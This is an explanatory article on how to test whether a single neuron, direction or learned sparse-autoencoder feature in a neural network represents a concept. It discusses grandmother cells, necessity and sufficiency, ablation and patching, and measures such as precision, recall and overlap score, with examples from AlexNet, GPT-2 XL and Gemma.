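# Testing whether one neuron or feature represents a concept in a neural network

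## Background on units, concepts and the claim to be tested

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are right, and nothing in the finished network explains what its parts do. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to work this out. Researchers often find that one part of a network responds strongly to, say, birds, but that isn't enough to show that the part represents the concept "bird". That conclusion can be wrong in several ways, and testing it takes several different experiments.

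### Neurons, directions and learned features

The smallest part that researchers usually test is the neuron. An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The weights and the constant stay fixed after training, but the activation varies with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes its numbers from the previous layer and passes its activation to the next.

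AlexNet, an image classifier that first showed many people what such networks could do, has 8 layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, according to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They describe a similar classifier, VGG-M, in more detail. A photograph passes first through banks of filters, which are small sets of weights that the network applies at every position in the image, and then through layers in which each neuron takes in the whole of the layer before. A class label comes out at the end. To see what the units of VGG-M respond to, researchers computed the images that would drive their activations as high as possible. Early layers gave edges, middle layers gave complex textures, and the last layer gave pictures resembling whole objects. For some units in the middle, nobody could put a meaningful description on the result.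 (A filter yields a whole grid of activations, one per position, and the usual name for this grid is a channel. Taking the highest or the average value in the grid turns a channel into one number per photograph.)

A language model works on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back to it (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each neuron produces a new activation at every token, so an "input" is a token together with the text before it, and a category such as Arabic script is a set of tokens.

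A direction could also represent a concept. It assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer. If the neurons' activations on an input are h₁ to hₙ and the weights are v₁ to vₙ, the direction's value is v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

A learned feature comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, trained on the activations of the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as a pair of functions, an encoder E that turns the list of activations h into a longer list z = E(h), and a decoder D that turns z back into an approximation of h. Training rewards a close approximation and pushes most entries of z to zero. If a layer has 512 neurons and the designer chooses an expansion factor of 8, z has 4,096 entries, and only a few are active on any one input. Each entry is a learned feature,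 which has one value per input and which the decoder associates with a direction in the original layer. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Claude's activations in that feature's direction in 2024, the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge.

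The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers mean by it, including a direction, an entry in an autoencoder and a node in a circuit. "Unit" is a more neutral term for anything that yields one number per input and that somebody proposes as a candidate for representing the concept, such as a neuron, a channel, a direction or a learned feature. A category is the set of inputs that the unit supposedly stands for. The tester has to define it beforehand with a written rule that settles, for example, whether a drawing of a penguin counts as a bird. Without a rule, it is easy to move awkward inputs in or out of the set once the results are in.

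### Localised and distributed codes

In a localised code, one unit represents the category by itself. In a distributed code, a pattern over many units represents the category, and each of those units also takes part in other patterns. The table gives invented activations of six neurons for three categories of photograph. Neurons A, B and C form a localised code, and neurons D, E and F form a distributed one.

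| Photograph of a | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two codes in the table carry the same information. Neuron A alone is enough to tell whether a photograph shows a bird, but an active neuron D shows only that it is a bird or a boat, and E or F is needed to tell which. If later layers rely on A, B and C, removing A takes away only the network's ability to recognize birds. If they rely on D, E and F instead, removing D impairs recognition of both birds and boats, perhaps only mildly, because the activations of E and F still differ across all three categories.

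The distributed half contains a localised unit of another kind, the direction D + E − F. Its value is 2 for a bird and 0 for a boat or a bus, so it singles out birds even though no neuron in that half does. Whether a code is localised therefore depends on what we count as a unit.

Whether a representation counts as localised or distributed also depends on the list of categories. Plaut and McClelland (2010) illustrate this in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* with an early model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is localised with respect to letters, because each unit stands for one letter in one position. The same layer is distributed with respect to words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words. They also note that spillover between similar words is hard to distinguish from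 a distributed pattern by looking at activity alone. In this model, for example, the input "blur" activates its own word unit strongly and the unit for "blue" partly.

Neurons in trained networks rarely correspond one-to-one with concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

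### The grandmother cell

Neuroscientists debated whether single neurons represent concepts long before image classifiers existed. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, each of which responds to one complex kind of thing, such as a face, a hand or a place. He expected these neurons to cluster in separate areas of the cortex, and predicted that destroying such an area would leave a patient unable to recognise the corresponding category. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the proposal to recordings in which cells further along the visual pathway responded to more and more specific stimuli, to experiments that damaged parts of monkeys' brains, and to patients who had lost the ability to recognise particular kinds of things.

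The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in person, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers his father and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. He can still conceive of a mother in general, but not of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

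Lettvin's imaginary experiment is fairly complete, since he says what the cells respond to, what the patient loses without them and what he keeps. The scientists who took up the term were less careful. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich (2019) observes that they often failed to distinguish a cell for one particular grandmother from a cell for grandmothers as a category, and gives this ambiguity as one reason the concept never became a proper scientific one.

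Researchers did find very selective cells. Gross's own group reported neurons in the monkey brain that responded to hands and to faces, and in 2005 a team recording from human patients found neurons that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that such findings make localised codes biologically plausible. Plaut and McClelland disagreed, replying that no finite set of pictures can show that a cell responds to only one thing. In one study, researchers recorded from 850 neurons while showing 27 faces and found a single neuron that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another, but it might also have responded to faces they didn't show. Plaut and McClelland also cite an estimate that a familiar thing activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the human hippocampus and the regions around it. That is about 2 million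 neurons for each thing, and each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 different things.

Their other objection concerned what counts as "one thing". Using the example of a vase of tulips on McClelland's dining table, they asked whether a localised code needs a unit for tulips, for each variety of tulip, or for each flower. They argued that however fine the categories are, some situation will require a finer distinction, which the unit will miss. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the theory only ever covered familiar categories. If McClelland cannot tell this tulip from any other, one unit for all tulips is enough. The unit may respond a little to similar flowers, as long as it passes some threshold only for tulips.

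That answer deals reasonably well with the tulips but less well with the worry about finite testing, where the disagreement was partly about terminology. Bowers held that a neuron can respond to several things while coding for one. Plaut and McClelland read this as a claim about where a system stores its knowledge, which is a separate matter from which units become active. They point out that in the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word lies entirely in the connections of a single unit, and removing that unit removes the model's knowledge of the word. Recordings of activity, however thorough, cannot establish that the knowledge is stored there.

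### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "this unit represents category C" therefore packs together claims about what activates the unit and claims about what the unit does. There are at least five of them:

- The unit fires only on C. Its precision is high: of the inputs that activate it, nearly all belong to C.
- The unit fires on all of C. Its recall is high: of the inputs in C, nearly all activate it.
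- The unit is causally necessary. Removing its activity destroys the behaviour that depends on C.
- The unit is causally sufficient. Inserting its activity produces that behaviour where it was absent.
- The unit has a specific effect. Intervening on it changes behaviour for C and leaves other categories and tasks nearly unchanged.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show birds, and a unit fires on 400 photographs, 380 of which show birds. Its precision is 380/400, or 95%, and its recall is 380/1,000, or 38%. The standard way to remove a unit's activity is ablation, which replaces it with a value that carries no information about the input. The standard way to insert activity is patching, which copies the unit's activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

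None of the five claims implies any of the others. Four hypothetical units, each from a different network that labels photographs, are enough to show this.

| Unit | Fires only on birds | Fires on all birds | Necessary for the label "bird" | Sufficient for the label "bird" | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp unit | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Wing unit | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
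| Flight unit | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Brake unit | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The lamp unit fires on every bird and on nothing else, but no later layer receives its activation, so removing or inserting it does not change the network's output. The wing unit fires on both birds and aeroplanes. Without it the network can label neither, and inserting its activity while the network processes a photograph of an empty lawn produces the label "bird". The flight unit fires only on birds in the air. Inserting its activity produces "bird" and affects no other label, but the network labels birds equally well without it because other units detect all birds by their beaks and feathers.

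The brake unit is active on everything except birds, and it suppresses the label "bird" when active. Replacing its activity with its average keeps it suppressing "bird" for every photograph, so that label never appears, while the other labels stay correct. Copying its inactive value from a bird photograph into a run on a bus photograph removes the suppression, but nothing in the bus photograph pushes the network towards "bird". For any two of the five columns, at least one row has a yes in the first and a no in the second, and at least one row has the reverse.

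Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, imagine a machine that serves people pie, salad, noodles or steak according to their medical readings. An extra output changes the color of a lamp to match the dish. The lamp is always right but has no part in serving the food. They suspect that grandmother cells are much the same, and their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in a monkey that was sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. Some neurons responded to only one of the two categories, but none of these responded to every picture in its category, so they had high precision and low recall. A computer program could tell from the recordings, with 83% success, whether the monkey had seen a tree. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded to only one category made no significant difference to the program's performance, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both and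 preferred one made it much worse.

This is good evidence that the selective neurons carried little information that was missing elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about causes than Thomas and French take it to be, because the experimenters removed the neurons only from the data. The monkey's brain might have relied on cells that were unnecessary for their program.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, divide the claim differently, into four tests derived from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts. They applied the tests to five image networks, using synthetic images in 18 classes built from eight simple concepts such as "ring" or "fuzzy". The networks did well on tests of whether their labels followed the relevant visual property, whether the same procedure could detect a concept in every instance of it, and whether removing one concept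 left the others intact. They failed the test of whether removing a concept damaged the labels that should depend on it. The method removed only one direction at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that a better method might change the result. The tests therefore showed that concepts could be detected and separated from one another, but did not show that those concepts affected the networks' labels.

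Millière and Buckner report that mainstream philosophical theories place three conditions on representation: the activity must carry information about the thing represented, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting. The last condition makes precision harder to interpret. A bird unit that fires on an aeroplane loses precision, but if the network then labels the aeroplane "bird", the mistake is what we would expect from a unit that represents birds. If the network still labels it "aeroplane", the activation looks more like evidence that the unit represents something else, perhaps wings.

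### Two meanings of "necessary and sufficient"

Philosophers use "necessary" and "sufficient" to state what it takes to belong to a category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are the people born within the sound of the Bow Bells. Being born there is necessary, since nobody else is a Cockney, and sufficient, since everybody born there is one.

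Experimenters use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. As Anderson and Sternberg (2019) explain in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, a gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process. It is sufficient if switching it on makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally would not. These are results of two separate experiments, and a gene can have one property without the other. If two genes can do the same job, each may be sufficient but neither necessary. A gene may also be necessary but not sufficient because it must act together with several others.

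Both meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient" apply to units, which can cause confusion. In the philosopher's sense, a unit's firing is sufficient for the input to belong to C if the unit has perfect precision, and necessary if it has perfect recall. The lamp unit meets both conditions, but in the experimenter's sense it is neither necessary nor sufficient for anything.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" entered the study of single neurons largely through the "command neuron", a cell that supposedly triggers a whole behaviour. In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall what led them in 1978 to define it as a cell whose activity is necessary and sufficient for a specific behaviour. They had been studying a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal candidate because of its extensive connections. Stimulating it never produced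 any behaviour and only altered activity that was already going on. The vocabulary is still in use. *Connectomes* describes a simulation of a whole fly brain in which researchers silence neurons to test their necessity and activate them to test their sufficiency, then check the predictions in living flies.

Some researchers question claims of necessity and sufficiency. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, gives the example of a brainstem structure found to be necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. Activating that structure cannot be sufficient on its own, because a mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. The same problem recurs inside the brain, where chemical signals can change how the circuits downstream of the structure behave, and the experimenter usually does not know what state those circuits were in.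 The structure is therefore sufficient only in combination with other conditions, most of them unknown, and a slightly different experiment may reach the opposite conclusion. Such hidden conditions mattered less in the early work, which studied simple invertebrate circuits a connection or two away from the behaviour. Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, also questions whether these claims should remain the field's standard of explanation.

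Anderson and Sternberg defend the practice but concede that it has limits. A negative result is hard to interpret because other parts may compensate for the missing one, and an animal that takes days or weeks to recover from surgery has time to adjust. They also allow that when an experiment silences and activates a whole population of neurons, different members may be responsible for the two effects, so the phrase applies only to the population as a whole. A necessary part may also have an uninteresting role. A car will not move without fuel, but filling the tank does not make it go faster, whereas pressing the accelerator does. Experimenters have to increase something as well as remove it to tell these two kinds of role apart.

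They still argue for intervening, and point to fields that relied on observation alone. Researchers on the body's daily clock spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell with the clock but did not drive it, before a genetic test led to the genes that do. The critics largely agree that such experiments are valuable, and Lindsay says outright that lesions and stimulation remain useful. They disagree about how much to conclude from the results. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* offers a sensible rule for brain areas dismissed as unnecessary after memory experiments, which is that such a result means the area is dispensable under a defined set of conditions. The same caution applies to sufficiency.

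Artificial networks make the rule easier to follow. As Barrett and colleagues point out, an experimenter can measure every unit, knows every weight and can intervene with complete precision, which leaves far fewer hidden conditions. Lindsay's point about joint sufficiency still applies, because a patched unit produces its effect through the rest of the network, whose activity depends on the current input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes ablation and patching as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", that is, over a stated range of inputs. An suitably limited claim would be "Replacing this neuron's activation with its average abolishes the label 'bird' on these 5,000 photographs". This claim does not cover what the same neuron does for drawings of birds, or what would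 have happened if the experimenter had replaced its activation with zero.

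## Choosing a candidate unit and measuring what it responds to

Researchers can check two of the five claims, that a unit fires only on members of its category and that it fires on all of them, without interfering with the network. They do this by running the network on a set of inputs and recording the activations. They first define a rule for the category, then search for a unit that seems to follow it, and then measure that unit on inputs not used in the search. Mistakes at any of these stages tend to make the unit seem to match the category better than it does.

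### The rule and the search

The rule has to be more exact than an ordinary phrase. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) discuss a neuron that supposedly represents "years between 2000 and 2003". People differ on whether such a phrase includes 2000 and 2003, and it is also unclear whether "the year before 2002" counts. The rule should also specify whether it applies to a whole photograph, a region of one or a single token, and how high an activation must be to count as firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while other researchers count only a unit's strongest responses, and this choice can change the result completely.

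Of the three common ways to find a candidate, the most popular is to run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that activate a unit most strongly. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two image classifiers, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as kitchens. They showed paid workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, cropped to the regions responsible, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. The percentage that fitted was the unit's precision, which was above 75% for about 60% of the units in each layer. Looking at the strongest activations is a good way to get ideas, but the workers chose the label and scored it on the same 60 images. The only images they saw that activated the unit weakly or not at all were three added to check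 that they were paying attention.

The other two methods start from the category. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise the category from a layer's activations. A linear probe learns one weight per neuron, so it amounts to a direction v, which the tester compares with the direction u of each candidate unit by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

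The similarity is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, a probe trained on neurons D, E and F from the earlier table might learn the direction D + E − F, whose similarity to neuron D is only 0.58. No single neuron is a close match, which suggests a distributed code.

The remaining method treats each unit as a classifier. For each one, the tester finds the threshold that best separates members of the category from everything else, and the unit that separates them best becomes the candidate.

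### Why the measurement needs fresh data

A layer can contain thousands of units, so the one that best matches a concept will look good partly by luck. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that each fire at random on half of all photographs. Given six photographs of birds and six of other things, on average one unit will fire on all six birds and nothing else, because there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to respond to 12 photographs. On the next 12 photographs, that unit will do no better than chance.

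Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how large this effect can be. They analyse the search for the best label for a given neuron, but their argument works equally well for the search for the best neuron for a given label. If somebody compares k candidates on n randomly drawn inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate's measured accuracy lies within this distance of its true accuracy:

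√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

For recall, n is the number of test inputs that belong to the category, and for precision it is the number that activate the unit. With 100 photographs of birds and δ = 0.05, the measured recall of a unit the tester picked in advance is within 14 percentage points of its true recall. If the tester picked the best of 4,096 units on those same photographs, the margin is 25 points. Measuring the chosen unit again on 100 new photographs of birds brings the margin back to 14 points.

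The number of candidates affects the margin only through its logarithm, so a somewhat larger collection can make up for a very wide search. About 330 birds would be enough in this example. Rare categories are a bigger problem. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a member of the category, a random sample needs 100,000 photographs to include 100 members. In Yan and colleagues' simulations of a category this rare, estimates of recall had much larger errors than estimates of precision.

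To test how much a unit's label depends on the particular photographs in the collection, one procedure draws 100 new collections of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and runs the labelling method on each. It then adds the most frequent labels to a set until together they account for 95 of the 100 runs, so a unit can end up with one label or several. The guarantee that this set contains the right label assumes that the label was among the candidates and that its true score is higher than any other label's by some fixed margin. If the right label wasn't a candidate, all 100 runs can return the same wrong one.

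### Near misses and changes of surface form

Random photographs make poor negative examples for a bird unit because most of them look nothing like a bird. A unit that responds to wings or open sky could pass such a test. The negatives must therefore include near misses, such as aeroplanes, bats, kites, and branches with no bird on them. Yan and colleagues give a medical example, in which a neuron in a chest X-ray model supposedly represents cloudy areas in the lung but responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. A test can reveal this mistake only if it includes X-rays of clear lungs with the markings or of cloudy lungs without them.

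Random sampling missed many errors when researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label on ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues then sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the highest scores and built a harder test for each. The test included sentences with words the label covers, and passages from a large body of text on which the neuron had fired, whether or not the label covered them. The average recall was 0.64 and the average precision was 0.50. (Huang and colleagues define the two terms the opposite way, so they report 0.64 as precision and 0.50 as recall.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

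A wrong label can score high when it is tested on the five passages that activate a neuron most strongly and five random ones. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so they match the label. The test reveals the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. If the test drew its examples from the label instead, about half would contain "2001" and reveal the error.

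Examples from the category need variety too. A unit for birds should respond to drawings and black-and-white photographs if the rule includes them, and a unit for a topic should respond however the topic is worded. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert between them letter by letter, producing two versions of a sentence that differ only in script. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's language model Gemma-3-27B. The units were learned features with automatically written labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory. Karne kept only features whose labels described a meaning and which had fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it.

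The table shows how often these features failed to fire on the same content in another form, at the shallowest and deepest of the four layers tested.

| Form of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labeled "Olympic athletes", for instance, fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every form except Serbian Cyrillic. Comparing English with Serbian is not quite fair, because Karne chose features that had already responded to the English and Russian sentences. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, because Karne used neither to select features. Karne suggests that the features are less reliable on forms that are rarer in the training text, and notes that a more general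 feature may be firing in place of the missing one. For a category such as Arabic script, the test has to hold the script fixed and vary the meaning instead.

Researchers can also estimate recall without a written label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a learned feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They looked at 1,347 features from a smaller Gemma model that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not seem to be the reason, because human judges who compared the failed passages with the originals rated 79% of them "indistinguishable", against 83% for passages that had activated the feature. Most of the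 features did well, so low recall is a problem for only some learned features. This method does not replace a rule, because it measures how well a feature covers passages like its own examples, which may be only a small part of the category a researcher has in mind.

### Measures of response

Once the tester has fixed an activation threshold, every input falls into one of four groups. Let a be the number of members of the category that activate the unit, b the number of non-members that activate it, c the number of members that don't, and d the number of non-members that don't. Most measures combine these four counts. Class selectivity instead uses the unit's average activation on members, m₁, and on non-members, m₀.

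The table compares two invented units on 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show birds. The "selective" unit, from the earlier example, fires on 380 bird photographs and 20 others, always with an activation of 1. The "loud" unit fires on 50 bird photographs with an activation of 20, and on 450 others with an activation of 1.

| Measure | Formula | Selective unit | Loud unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
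| Recall | a / (a + c) | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| True negative rate | d / (b + d) | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| Informedness | recall + true negative rate − 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| F1 score | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Overlap score | a / (a + b + c) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Class selectivity | (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀) | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The true negative rate is the share of non-members that do not activate the unit. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires equally often on members and non-members. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is close to the lower of the two when they differ a lot.

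The loud unit fires on 5% of the bird photographs and 5% of the others, so we can't use its firing to tell whether a photograph shows a bird. Its class selectivity is still 0.90, because when it does fire, it fires 20 times as strongly on birds as on anything else. A few extreme responses can therefore produce a high class selectivity. The true negative rate is not very informative by itself either, since a unit that never fires has a true negative rate of 100%.

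### The butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues (2020) compared several of these measures on a large set of units in the image classifier AlexNet and found that the results differed greatly. The clearest case is unit 1199 in the layer called fc6. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies. Its precision is therefore 98% by the method of Zhou and colleagues, which makes it look like a nearly perfect monarch detector.

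However, the full set of 721,536 photographs contained 1,241 monarchs, and only those 59 activated the unit strongly enough to reach the top 60. At that threshold, the unit's recall is below 5%, its F1 score is 0.09 and its overlap score is 0.05. Of the remaining monarchs, 1,110 activated the unit less strongly and 72 did not activate it at all. A lower threshold would catch more monarchs, and counting any activation above zero would raise recall to 94%.

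But a lower threshold also lets in photographs without a monarch, which far outnumber those with one. A hypothetical unit with a recall of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.92 would have an informedness of 0.82 and would seem to be a good detector. On the same photographs, it would fire on about 1,117 monarchs and on 8% of the 720,295 photographs without a monarch, which is about 57,600. Roughly 98% of the photographs that activate this unit would show something else.

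Only one photograph in about 580 shows a monarch, so false activations outnumber correct ones even when the error rate on the other photographs is small. The true negative rate would have to be about 99.8% for half of the activating photographs to show monarchs. Gale and colleagues call the 98% figure a "false alarm rate", but that term more commonly means the share of non-members that activate the unit, which is 8% here. The 98% is one minus precision, and calling it that avoids the confusion.

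One study concluded that two measures, precision among the top images and class selectivity, make units look more selective than they are. Even the most selective units missed most of their category, fired on many other things, or did both. None was nearly as selective as the localised units that researchers had reported in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

### Parts, textures and Network Dissection

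One could reasonably reply that unit 1199 detects something other than monarchs, such as an orange and black wing pattern. Its category would then exclude monarchs with closed or hidden wings and include any other photograph with the pattern. The workers who labelled units for Zhou and colleagues could classify a theme as a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, a whole object or a scene, and they assigned many units to the simpler types. The network trained on objects had more units for object parts than the one trained on scenes.

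This reply replaces the original claim with a new one, which needs its own test. Researchers need to write a rule for the wing pattern, apply it to new photographs without using the unit's activations, and measure the unit on those photographs. If the 72 monarchs with zero activation have their wings in full view, the new claim fails too.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a method that compares a unit with many kinds of category at once. They assembled a collection of images that people had labelled with objects, parts of objects, scenes, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so researchers can distinguish a unit that responds to a cat's leg from one that responds to the whole cat.

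The method takes the grid of activations that a channel produces for each image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of all its activations exceed. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and marks the regions above the threshold. For each concept it then adds up, over the whole collection, the pixels where the marked region M and the concept's labelled region L coincide, and divides by the pixels that lie in either:

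overlap score = pixels in both M and L / pixels in M or L

This is the overlap score from the table above, usually called intersection over union, applied to pixels instead of whole photographs. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label. Bau and colleagues count the unit as a detector if it scores above 0.04. This is a lenient standard, because two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when just under 8% of each overlaps the other. *Network Dissection* reports that different cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks compare with one another. That justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, but it does not show that a unit scoring just above 0.04 represents anything.

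Human raters also judged the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted the method's label for 71% of the units that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures, compared with 82% of the human labels. The method can only use concepts in the collection as labels, so it cannot label the butterfly unit with a wing pattern that nobody has marked.

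In another experiment they replaced the 256 channels of that last layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The new directions contain the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single channels in this layer therefore match human concepts much better than random directions do. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that individual channels are worth testing, and it does not depend much on the choice of cut-off.

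*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the regions people label and the regions that activate the units match only to about 30%. It also points out that the method does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept, which no measure of response can show.

### Checking the measures themselves

With so many measures in use, it would help to know which of them can tell a right label from a wrong one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 of them. They begin with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. The label "dog" has perfect recall, because every dog activates it. Only "pet" has both, so a measure that uses precision alone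 cannot rule out labels that are too broad, and one that uses recall alone cannot rule out labels that are too narrow. (Oikarinen and colleagues also use the two terms the other way round.)

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests for measures of how well a label fits a neuron. The missing-labels test takes the correct label for a neuron and removes a random half of the category's inputs. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the category is twice its original size. Both changes make the label worse, so a usable measure should give it a lower score. They ran the tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and on real units in image and language models. To pass, a measure's score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

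Five of the 18 measures passed: the F1 score, the overlap score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the balance between precision and recall over many thresholds. Cosine similarity here compares a unit's activations on all the inputs with the labels. Precision and recall each failed when used alone, as did the average of recall and the true negative rate, which always ranks units in the same order as informedness.

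The reason is again that most categories are rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1,000 members of a category among a million inputs, and somebody mistakenly removes 500 of them from the category. The unit still fires on all the remaining members, so recall stays at 1. The 500 removed inputs now count as false positives, but there are 999,500 non-members, so the true negative rate is still 0.9995. Informedness barely changes, while precision and the overlap score both fall to 0.5. Class selectivity is not among the 18 measures, but it has the same weakness. If the unit's activation is 1 whenever it fires, removing half the members lowers its class selectivity only from 1 to 0.999.

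The choice of inputs also matters. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples, but it failed the extra-labels test when half the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most. OpenAI used this kind of sample for its GPT-2 XL scores, and Oikarinen and colleagues see this as the reason those scores were so much better than Huang and colleagues' results. Test inputs written by a language model have the opposite weakness. They favour labels that are too narrow, because they never include every member of the category.

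Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. A second experiment tested which measures pick out the right label, using units whose function is known, such as the final units of a classifier, each of which stands for one class by design. Correlation did best, possibly because it needs no threshold. Its average score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for F1 and overlap and 0.67 for precision alone. Learned features don't come with known correct answers, but artificial data can supply them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features, trains sparse autoencoders on them, and scores each learned feature by its precision, recall and F1 score against the known feature it matches best.

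For most purposes, it makes sense to report precision and recall separately, along with the threshold and the share of inputs that belong to the category. A summary such as the F1 score can be used to rank candidates, but it doesn't distinguish a unit's false positives from its false negatives.

### Units that respond to an absence

All of these measures look for things that activate a unit. Some units also depend on what is missing from the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit is easy to build. Let p stand for the amount of evidence for a Border Collie in a photograph, let q stand for the evidence for a Leonberger, another breed of dog, and let the unit compute

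activation = max(0, p − 2q)

The unit's activation is 1 if only the collie is present and 0 if both dogs are. The photographs that activate it most will all show Border Collies and no Leonbergers, but they will also show no buses or pianos, so nobody could tell from them that Leonbergers matter. Photographs of Leonbergers alone do not help much either, because the activation function replaces every negative total with zero, which gives the unit the same activation as for an empty lawn. To detect the Leonberger's effect, the tester has to read the total before that step or add a Leonberger to a photograph that already activates the unit.

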